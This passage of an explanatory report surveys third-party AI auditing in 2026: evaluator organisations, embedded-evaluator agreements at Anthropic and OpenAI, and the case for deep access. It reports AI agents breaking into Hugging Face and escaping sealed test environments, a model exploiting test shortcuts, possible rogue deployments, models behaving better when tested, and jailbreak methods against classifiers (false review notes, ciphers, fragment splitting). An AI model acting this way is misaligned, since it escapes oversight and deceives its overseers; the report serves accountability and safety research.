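# Third-party AI auditing: the evaluators, how embedded audits work, and objections to relying on one evaluator

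## What third-party AI auditing is and how it began

Third-party AI auditing is the examination of an AI company's models and safety practices by people outside the company. It mostly concerns frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. These companies test their own models and publish accounts of the results. Outsiders can rarely check those accounts, because much of the evidence behind them (training data, test logs, records of internal decisions) is confidential. An auditor sees some of that evidence and reports on whether it supports the company's claims.

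Accountants, product-testing laboratories and food inspectors have done comparable work for decades. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI still receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains. Until recently, most of that scrutiny consisted of testing a model from the outside shortly before or after its release. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators access to their internal systems and staff.

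### Evaluation, red-teaming, risk report, audit

People often use these words interchangeably, and a good deal of confusion about who has "audited" what comes from that.

An evaluation is a single test or measurement. That is how OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines the word, and the same glossary reserves "assessment" for a broader judgment that may also draw on documents and interviews. One example is the measurement of "time horizon" by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose full name is Model Evaluation and Threat Research. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete at a given reliability, counting length in the time a human would need. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the first estimate was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had gained some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and without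 those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Even a careful result of this kind describes one model under one set of conditions, and nobody can read off it whether the company stores the model securely or keeps its own safety promises. (Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more widely, for any analysis of a model or of the organisation that runs it. The narrower sense is handier for keeping tests and audits apart.)

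In red-teaming, the tester acts as an attacker and tries to get past a particular safeguard. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, red-teamed GPT-5.5, its experts found a single attack pattern that got the model to produce forbidden material on cyberattacks across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. A successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but a failed one shows much less, since another attacker may have more skill or time. Brundage and colleagues therefore treat the worst thing a tester finds as only a lower bound on the harm a system could do.

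A risk report is an AI company's own written argument about how dangerous its models are and why the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic published one in August 2026, with a chapter on chemical and biological weapons. With most major releases, companies also issue a system card describing the new model's properties and risks. Auditors work from both documents, much as accountants work from a firm's financial statements.

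Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. They want auditors to compare companies with outside standards as well as check their claims, because an auditor who checked only claims would have to pass a company that claimed almost nothing.

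The nearest thing to an audit before 2026 was probably METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR examined Anthropic's method, evaluation results and descriptions of deployment and safeguards, whereas an ordinary evaluator would have run its own test. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit supports. They also write that frontier AI auditing in their full sense, with deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist at the end of 2025, so it seems fairest to call the METR review a forerunner.

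### First, second and third parties

Auditors in many industries classify checks by who carries them out. This scheme also works fairly well for AI, and *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes an AI version.

In a first-party check, a company tests its own product. OpenAI does this when its staff test a new model under the Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In a second-party check, the customer or someone the customer hires tests whether the product meets the terms of the contract. For example, a public agency buying a facial recognition system might test it for racial bias before paying. In a third-party check, the tester is neither maker nor buyer. One example is METR's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5's ability to speed up AI research and development. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*,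 METR worked under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the published summary, though METR approved the final text.

Writers on auditing disagree about whether an evaluator hired by the company being audited counts as third-party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls an auditor the company hires "external" and reserves "third-party" for those it has not hired, including regulators, journalists and nonprofits. *Outsider Oversight* uses the terms in nearly the opposite way. It defines a third-party auditor as someone engaged specifically to do the audit, and "external" oversight as requiring that there be no contractual tie. It treats the work of journalists and academics as valuable but not conventionally considered auditing.

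The companies use the looser sense. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) applies the term "third party" to outside testers generally, and notes that OpenAI offers to pay all of them and that some decline. METR comes close to meeting even the strict definition, since it is funded by donations and takes no fees, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. Readers therefore learn little from the label alone, and more from asking who paid, who decided what the evaluator could see, and who had the final say on publication.

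### What outsiders could do before 2026

METR began as ARC Evals, a team within a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center. Before launching GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI gave the team early access to several versions of the model. The team could not fine-tune them, meaning train them further for a particular kind of task, which can bring out abilities that don't appear in ordinary use. It also never had access to the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solve problems better. Weaknesses in both areas were among the things that had limited the earlier versions in the team's tests. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 system card that a reliable judgment would require both the final model and fine-tuning by the evaluators.

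Some observers came to think of METR as the industry's auditor, but METR publicly said that it had not "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It described the work as an informal pilot of what an audit might involve, or as a research collaboration. METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally expected its results to inform the decision to release a model, and it had lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs. METR's position in late 2026 is very different, but evaluators and companies bargained that year over adequate access and the right to publish, both of which METR had lacked in 2023.

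By 2025 outside testing had become routine at OpenAI, and that November the company published excerpts from its contracts with testers. Testers signed non-disclosure agreements. They could use their results for non-commercial research and publication if OpenAI first reviewed the text and approved it in writing. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models, the testers' own work product and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI described its review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and said that payment never depended on the result. Several evaluators published reports after such a review, including METR on GPT-5 and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, on the earlier model o1. Readers could not know whether OpenAI had declined to approve other reports.

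At the end of 2025, most evaluators had black-box access, which let them send inputs to a model through a programming interface and study its outputs. Few had gray-box access, which adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before it answers). White-box access, which exposes the model's internal numbers and structure, was rarer still. Brundage and colleagues found that assessments seldom lasted more than a few weeks and often took only days, whereas certifying an aircraft takes months. Evaluators faced low limits on how many requests they could send, software faults that appeared only after hours of testing, and companies that changed the model during the test. They worked under confidential, individually negotiated contracts. Because companies kept updating their products afterwards, a finding might describe an earlier version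 of the system.

There were exceptions, and they grew more frequent. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during its development) and versions with fewer safeguards, and it let several organisations read the chain of thought. A few months later, Brundage and colleagues wrote that evaluators received chain of thought rarely if ever, and that the pilots that did include it tended to be short and narrow, with companies sometimes providing fixed examples instead of continuous access. These accounts could both be true if a few favoured evaluators had much better access than the rest. OpenAI says METR and Apollo Research have used chain-of-thought access since GPT-5.

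OpenAI also tried a different arrangement for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released for anyone to download and modify. The worry was that a malicious user might retrain the model for biological or cyber attacks. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat OpenAI's experiments, so the company asked them to criticise its methods and results instead. The exchange took several weeks and led OpenAI to change the final procedure. This was closer to an audit than a test through an interface would have been. But OpenAI still chose which materials the reviewers saw, so they could not find out what other evidence existed.

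### From the summer incidents to the first agreements

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same summer, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had left test environments meant to be sealed and entered outside organisations' systems. METR examined the first case with Redwood Research, another nonprofit, and then began to investigate Anthropic's.

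On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to these events with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a more capable group of agents that behaved as OpenAI's had could cause catastrophic damage. The first step of his plan was for every frontier company to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded third-party evaluators. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning whether models pursue the aims their developers intend. They would examine the training process as well as the finished model.

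Amodei argued in the essay that a promise to go slower is worth little unless somebody can check it, and that embedding evaluators is the key to checking any such promise. He cited a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's own employees. The comparison is imperfect because bank supervisors have legal authority, while Anthropic was inviting its evaluators in. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and called on governments to require it of the other frontier companies.

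Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X the same day. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Neither pledge came with settled terms, and Anthropic conceded that no agreed standards yet existed for evaluators' access, reporting or funding. Within weeks, leaders of the major laboratories also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that included a commitment to outside auditors.

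Anthropic first announced Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, was to lead the work. Anthropic would pay Accenture directly, and the two companies were already commercial partners. A more substantial agreement, with METR, followed on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes six METR employees with company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Meanwhile, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report under much narrower terms.

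From mid-August to late October, Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews with staff for a study of how fast the company's models were improving. This was some of the deepest outside work of that autumn, and it did not come from the pledges. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the collaboration began well before the embedding programme and was separate from it. The relationship that the October agreement formalised was therefore already several years old and had been getting closer before Amodei wrote about embedding, which probably helps explain how METR could start so quickly.

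OpenAI's agreements with four organisations came on 16 November. Apollo Research would assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and METR would look at alignment and at OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire would study the inner workings of models during training, and Transluce would look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo planned to put six people inside OpenAI for four months.

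In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement fell short of what Altman had promised in September. He has a point about the wording. OpenAI offered its assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed, which is less access than an employee has. OpenAI called the agreements a first phase, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company expected further embedded engagements in the longer term.

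At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed embedded evaluators among five principles for future legislation on frontier AI. In the meantime, the evaluators at both companies were there by agreement with those companies.

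## The organisations that evaluate frontier AI

There is no settled list of the organisations that evaluate frontier AI. California's governor signed a law in September 2026 creating a state registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). For now, anyone mapping the field has to rely on the evaluators' own pages and the press. The bodies that test models are nonprofits, companies or parts of a government. A few other groups write standards for auditors or represent them but do no testing. Outsiders easily mistake these groups for auditors, since a name like "AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute" suggests a laboratory.

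The field is small. CNBC (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI were looking for help from a handful of small groups, most of them nonprofits. The table shows the field in late 2026, with the organisations that do no testing in the last three rows. A dash means the table gives no figure or name.

| Body | Legal form | What it tests | Size and funding | Companies it works with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
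| METR | Nonprofit | What AI agents can do alone; misalignment; companies' monitoring | Under 50 staff; about $71 million in commitments, February to August 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon |
| Redwood Research | Nonprofit | Loss of human control; monitoring of agents | — | OpenAI |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Behaviour of models and agents, including sycophancy and self-harm | Donations | OpenAI |
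| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Biological capabilities | — | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | Safeguards against misuse | — | OpenAI |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation since January 2026 | Scheming (covert work against developers' intentions) | Seed investment and some philanthropy | OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Company | Inner workings of models | — | OpenAI |
| Vals AI | Company | Performance on industry tasks | About 30 staff; $40 million round in August 2026 | — |
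| Faculty | Business within Accenture | Safeguards; whether models act in line with human values | Anthropic pays for its evaluation work | Anthropic |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | Cyber and biological misuse; safeguards | Roughly $80 million a year | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | Part of the US Commerce Department | Capabilities that bear on national security | $10 million a year | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
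| AVERI | Nonprofit think tank | Nothing; works on audit standards | $7.5 million raised by January 2026 | — |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Network of evaluators | Nothing itself; publishes the AEF-1 standard | 12 member organisations | — |
| Fathom | Policy nonprofit | Nothing; designs licensing schemes | — | — |

### Nonprofits

METR has probably had the widest access of any private evaluator. It has been a separate nonprofit since the end of 2023, and now describes its aim as understanding whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Its early research measured what agents could do at a computer. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether a company could detect and contain them.

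According to its *Updates*, METR published four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or chapters of them between March and November 2026. It also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. Its staff tried to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, working with a researcher from Redwood Research on OpenAI's system.

In May METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its researchers could use the most capable internal models at all four companies and learned non-public details of how the companies used them. METR judged that some of these agents might have been both able and inclined to set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate unknown to the company and without its approval. It did not think they could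 have kept a large one secret once the company went looking for it. METR thinks periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising for this kind of risk than the usual assessment of a single model at release. No other private evaluator in the table seems to have published anything of similar breadth.

METR's funding has grown quickly. CNBC puts its 2024 contributions at $13.6 million, and in August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The two figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. For example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that in October 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, raised about $38 million for a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND. METR's share was about $17 million, more than all the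 contributions it recorded for that year. The figures therefore don't show that METR's annual income has grown fivefold, though it clearly has far more money than it did.

Its staff has not grown on the same scale. CNBC counted fewer than 50 full-time employees in October, so the six people METR assigned to Anthropic that month are more than a tenth of the organisation. Its size also makes security harder, because evaluators who hold AI companies' secrets are attractive targets and METR has far fewer people to protect those secrets than the companies do. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its public-facing systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

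METR takes no fees from AI companies but takes some money from governments. Its supporters include the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, the EU body responsible for general-purpose AI, on assessing loss-of-control risks. Governments therefore rely on METR for some of their expertise.

Redwood Research works on nearly the same problem, the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes one of its researchers, Alex Mallen, on how hard it is to know whether a test result holds outside the test. Mallen nonetheless thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of a longer-term goal. Redwood did its best-known outside work of 2026 through METR, first on the Hugging Face incident and then in the three-week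 test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, mostly builds tools for other people to examine models, such as Docent, which helps users analyse what an AI agent did. Transluce has applied its methods to sycophancy (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear), self-harm, and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. It reports that developers have used its systems in aligning models such as Claude 4, and that governments use them in evaluations. Transluce is therefore both an evaluator and a supplier to evaluators and developers. It also chairs the field's main association.

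SecureBio tests what models know and can do in biology. Its work on OpenAI's Astra model shows how little time a specialist may get. OpenAI had agreed to five business days of testing before the public release, and SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but it then received only four. NPR took these details from a disclosure in which SecureBio also noted that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The result can still be useful, but it reflects what a few people could find in four business days.

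FAR.AI is a research nonprofit that looks for ways around models' safeguards, and OpenAI has used it as an outside tester. It also belongs to a consortium run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST lists universities and the accounting firms Deloitte and Ernst & Young among the other members. Membership does not mean that NIST has approved an organisation as an auditor.

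### Companies

Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the charity that had housed it, to become a public benefit corporation, so older descriptions of it as a nonprofit are out of date. A public benefit corporation may make a profit for its investors but also has a stated public purpose. Apollo said it was changing mainly because it expected the market for safety research and evaluations to keep growing and thought a nonprofit would struggle to serve it at scale.

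Apollo's researchers have since continued to evaluate frontier models, especially for scheming, while a separate team builds products, starting with software that monitors AI coding agents. The team planned to first approach companies at the forefront of building or using agents. The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's first round of investment, and philanthropy still pays for part of the governance work and some of the research. To protect its original purpose, Apollo reserved certain board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, took the first of these reserved seats, which was one of three on the board at the time.

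Apollo also has a governance team, which writes about policy instead of testing models. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), the team works on loss of control, the automation of AI research, and internal deployment, meaning a company's use of its own models before or without releasing them.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Most evaluators judge a model by its behaviour, but a model that detects a test can behave better than it normally would. Interpretability might give evidence that is harder to fake.

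Vals AI is a for-profit startup that builds benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, to measure how models perform in particular industries. It grew from 8 employees to roughly 30 during 2026, and in August it announced a $40 million funding round. This growth is better evidence of businesses' interest in whether models do useful work than of demand for safety audits. These benchmarks can help a buyer choose between two models, but they are not designed to find out whether a model would deceive its developers.

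Faculty is the specialist AI business of Accenture, a consulting company far larger than any of the nonprofits. Its employees are to test safeguards at Anthropic and assess whether models will behave in line with human values. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, but has said that evaluators should eventually be funded by pooled or government sources. A large consultancy can supply people much faster than METR can hire them. It is harder to judge whether those people will have the right expertise, since Faculty has so far published much less on frontier models than METR or Apollo.

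### Government institutes

The two government bodies with the longest record of testing frontier models are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. By October 2026, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name reflects an executive order directing federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

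The clearest account of what such institutes do with deep access is Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It describes about a year of work on Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic uses to detect and block jailbreaks, which are requests phrased or disguised so that the model answers when it should refuse. Anthropic gave the government teams several versions of the filters before and after release, along with models ranging from fully protected to unprotected. The testers could first develop an attack on an unprotected model, then refine it against progressively stronger defences. They also saw internal documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, and could read the scores the filters assigned to each message, which showed them immediately whether a change in wording had helped.

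The testers found that they could get requests past the filters by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material, by using ciphers or swapped characters, or by splitting a harmful text into fragments that looked harmless. They also found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many different requests. Anthropic responded by rebuilding the architecture of its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that one attack. The testers also built a system that improved attacks automatically.

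OpenAI published a similar account the same month. CAISI's testers had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within a business day. UK AISI had tested OpenAI's defences against biological misuse.

A good private red team could have found many of the same flaws. Government testers have an advantage mainly where the relevant knowledge is secret. A tester needs to know the correct answer to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon or break into a defended network, and states classify much of that knowledge. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding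 Frontier AI National Security Testing*, experts from across the government can take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies, regularly gives feedback. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, although private evaluators sometimes get these too, as they did for GPT-5.

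Governments can also keep test questions secret over the long term, which matters because models trained on published tests score better than they should. In July 2026 NIST opened a platform that grades models on data it does not release (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In October Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed in partnership with CAISSI. Its 600 questions cover chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, and Scale ran it on about 30 models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* gives typical accuracy as 50%, and about 67% for the best models. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

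Both institutes work with the companies by agreement rather than through a power to demand models. Anthropic described its collaboration with them as voluntary, and CAISI's testing depends on agreements it negotiates with developers. In this respect a government evaluator is in much the same position as METR, though it can bring different resources to the test.

CAISSI's condition has worsened since the May announcement. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A new director lost the job within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November. It had also stopped publishing its research on how safely particular models performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. In October it helped the National Security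 Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency write ten voluntary practices for handling AI incidents during training and testing, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes, but such advice doesn't replace published results. The White House also completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

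The centre has also moved closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, described a plan for three senior officials to report to the president's science and cybersecurity advisers. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the government had asked staff to report to the White House informally. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. The loss of published results is the more immediate problem for the public, because outsiders don't learn whether a model passed when it is tested in a classified environment.

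Government evaluators cooperate through a network that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met in Seoul in 2026 to compare evaluation methods. The network is a forum for measurement science and doesn't certify models.

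### Bodies that write standards or represent evaluators

Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI as a policy researcher and adviser, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. It published *Frontier AI Auditing* at the same time. Brundage told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, that AVERI is a think tank and has no interest in conducting audits itself. He expects accounting and testing firms, or new startups, to conduct them, and suggests mixed teams with people from audit firms, cybersecurity companies, safety nonprofits and universities. At its launch AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to cover 14 staff for two years. The $13 million goal is a small fraction of METR's commitments, but writing standards costs less than testing models.

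The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce's announcement of the launch, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists researchers from METR, SecureBio, RAND and AVERI among the speakers. The forum's main product is the AEF-1 standard of December 2025, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. It includes a list of questions about the conditions of an evaluation and about conflicts of interest, and evaluators can publish their answers alongside their results. SecureBio did this when it disclosed its four days with Astra. The forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters.

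Evaluators adopt AEF-1 voluntarily and report on themselves, so the standard reveals bad conditions but doesn't prevent them. It let readers see that OpenAI had given SecureBio a fifth of the time often needed, but it did not get SecureBio more time.

Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the forum, counts twelve member organisations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) names four of them: METR, Transluce, Guidelight AI Standards and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. He criticises the forum because many members share donors and former colleagues. Over 100 people had signed the forum's September letter when it appeared, and the total later passed 200. The signatories include the heads of FAR.AI, Vals AI, Fathom and AVERI, but all signed in a personal capacity, so the list of signatories does not show which organisations are members.

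Fathom is a policy nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman. In June 2025 it proposed that governments license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check AI companies against safety criteria. It helped draft a federal bill on the subject. Fathom would help design the market for audits, and other organisations would do the checking.

### Where evaluators overlap and where there are gaps

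Far more evaluators work on misalignment and loss of control than on any other subject. METR, Apollo, Redwood, Transluce and Goodfire all do, and Faculty's task at Anthropic touches on them. Their methods differ enough to complement each other. Apollo looks for covert behaviour, Goodfire examines the model's internals, and METR and Redwood test whether a company would notice if an agent misbehaved. Much of this overlap exists across the field rather than at any one company. OpenAI has agreements with several of these groups, whereas METR does most of the embedded work on the subject at Anthropic.

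Outside evaluation of the automation of AI research, one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down, depends heavily on METR. METR reviewed the chapter on the subject in both of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports, and in October it published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Apollo's governance team also writes about the subject. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, has the money to do more. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists an October 2026 grant of $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving, more than twice CAISSI's annual budget. But METR has access to a company's internal data on this subject, which is harder to get than funding.

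SecureBio is the only private specialist in biological weapons in the table, and the government institutes are a second and third source of expertise. Chemical weapons are covered less well. No private evaluator in the table focuses mainly on chemistry, though SecureBio's review of Anthropic's risk report included chemical weapons and DualChem adds a way to measure models' answers. No private evaluator in the table seems to cover nuclear or radiological weapons. This is probably unavoidable because so much of the relevant knowledge is secret, and the public has to trust governments to do the testing.

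None of the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in the autumn made offensive cyber capabilities a private evaluator's main subject, even though AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems had set off the rush to embed evaluators. UK AISI has expert attackers, as its work on GPT-5.5 showed, and CAISI also tests cyber capabilities. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR gave agents hacking challenges that included an attack on METR's own infrastructure.

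Transluce has evaluated harm to users' mental health under AEF-1, but few of the other organisations work on it. Company conduct gets even less coverage. No organisation in the table specialises in checking whether an AI company guards its models against theft, or whether managers follow the company's own safety rules. The closest work is METR's tests of monitoring systems. Financial auditors and security firms know how to do parts of this work, which is a reason to use Brundage's mixed teams. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum likewise asks companies to embed several organisations across the main areas of risk, each with deep expertise in its own area.

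Coverage also varies by company. METR's Frontier Risk Report examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. By late November 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had announced agreements for evaluators to work inside their companies. Microsoft and xAI have testing agreements with CAISSI, whose recent findings are not public.

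## Why auditors are placed inside AI companies

Evaluators can learn a lot about an AI model from outside the company that built it, but advocates of embedding argue that they would still miss evidence about risk. Much of that evidence is confidential, and outsiders can't check the summaries that companies publish. Tests of a finished model reveal little about how the company trained it or how its staff use models internally. Advocates conclude that someone the public has reason to trust needs to see inside the company. The claims about evidence are fairly solid, but the case for embedding needs more support than it usually gets, because it isn't obvious that seeing inside a company requires working there.

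### From confidential evidence to an auditor inside

Brundage and colleagues accept that companies often have good reasons for secrecy. A full description of a safeguard helps people defeat it, and companies already withhold details of how an attacker might use a model to build a weapon. Confidential information will probably matter more as models improve. A company may keep its riskiest system for its own staff, or give selected customers a version with fewer guardrails. Readers would learn nothing about either one from a longer system card for the public product.

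Readers of published summaries also usually can't tell the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Expert reviewers can at least find weak reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on that subject, partly because a staff survey it cited provided little evidence about the overall risk. But reviewers of a company's documents still depend on those documents. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, warns in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that documents represent intended designs, which may differ from what the company actually operates.

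Tests before release also come too late for some risks. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and this now happens. The policy commentator Anton Leicht, in *Send Them In*, points out that a week after GPT-6 Astra surprised its first users, OpenAI revealed that it was already using a better model internally on famous mathematical problems. Leicht also argues that many of the worst risks come from decisions about how to set up a training run, long before there is a product to test. For systems already in use, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, argue that short-term tests reveal little about real-world performance.

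Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for an audit whose findings are correct for what it examined but don't hold for the company as a whole. An auditor might find the flagship product well controlled while staff use a research model with far wider permissions. The company might loosen a filter after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still help when an agent breaks the task into small steps. The public interface might be secure while the servers holding the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) are not, so a thief could steal the weights and run the model without its safeguards.

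All this shows that someone should be able to see inside AI companies. The companies' own safety staff already can, but they work under pressure to meet release dates, and Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) adds that internal auditors may go easy on colleagues they don't want to slow down. Governments could do the auditing instead, but Leicht prefers private evaluators. He argues that the US government lacks the expertise, that its departments are fighting over who runs AI policy, that evaluators already get on with the companies' safety teams, and that officials sitting permanently inside private companies would be too intrusive. These are reasonable points about the United States in 2026. His claim that evaluators can grow quickly is harder to accept, because METR, the strongest of them, is still small.

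An evaluator doesn't necessarily need an office at the company. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay comparing AI with nuclear power and finance, treats physical presence as a practical detail. British bank supervisors tend not to station staff permanently in banks, while one of the main US bank regulators does. The essay puts more weight on the right to ask for almost anything, a steady flow of information, and keeping the same people on one company long enough to understand it.

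Still, evaluators who work in an AI company's office can examine a model's weights without taking a copy away. They also hear things that nobody has put in a report, which should help them verify the company's practices, as Amodei wants. But working on site is not enough if their permissions are narrow.

### The Brundage proposal and its four levels

The January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues is still the most detailed account of what auditors should do with this kind of access. It defines frontier AI auditing as checking a company's claims and measuring the company against outside standards, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft or sabotage, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

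Some fields outside AI commonly test at several stages, keep monitoring after approval, examine the organisation as well as the product, and have rules for conflicts of interest. These fields include food and product testing, aviation and other safety-critical engineering, penetration testing (hired hackers attacking a client's systems), and financial auditing. The short tests of single models that were usual in AI at the end of 2025 lacked most of these features, and few assessors looked at how companies made safety decisions. Some professions would not count even the best AI assessments, such as METR's sabotage review, as audits.

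The paper doesn't present the older industries as models of success. Enron and Wirecard had auditors but still collapsed in accounting scandals, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes happened after the regulator had for years let Boeing certify much of its own work. Several people who wrote the paper work for METR, Apollo, Transluce or AVERI, which would benefit from more demand for audits or more influence over them. The paper's observations about current practice are fairly easy to check against the evaluators' own reports, but its estimates of cost and timing deserve more caution.

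The four AI Assurance Levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access | Conclusion it could support | What could still mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
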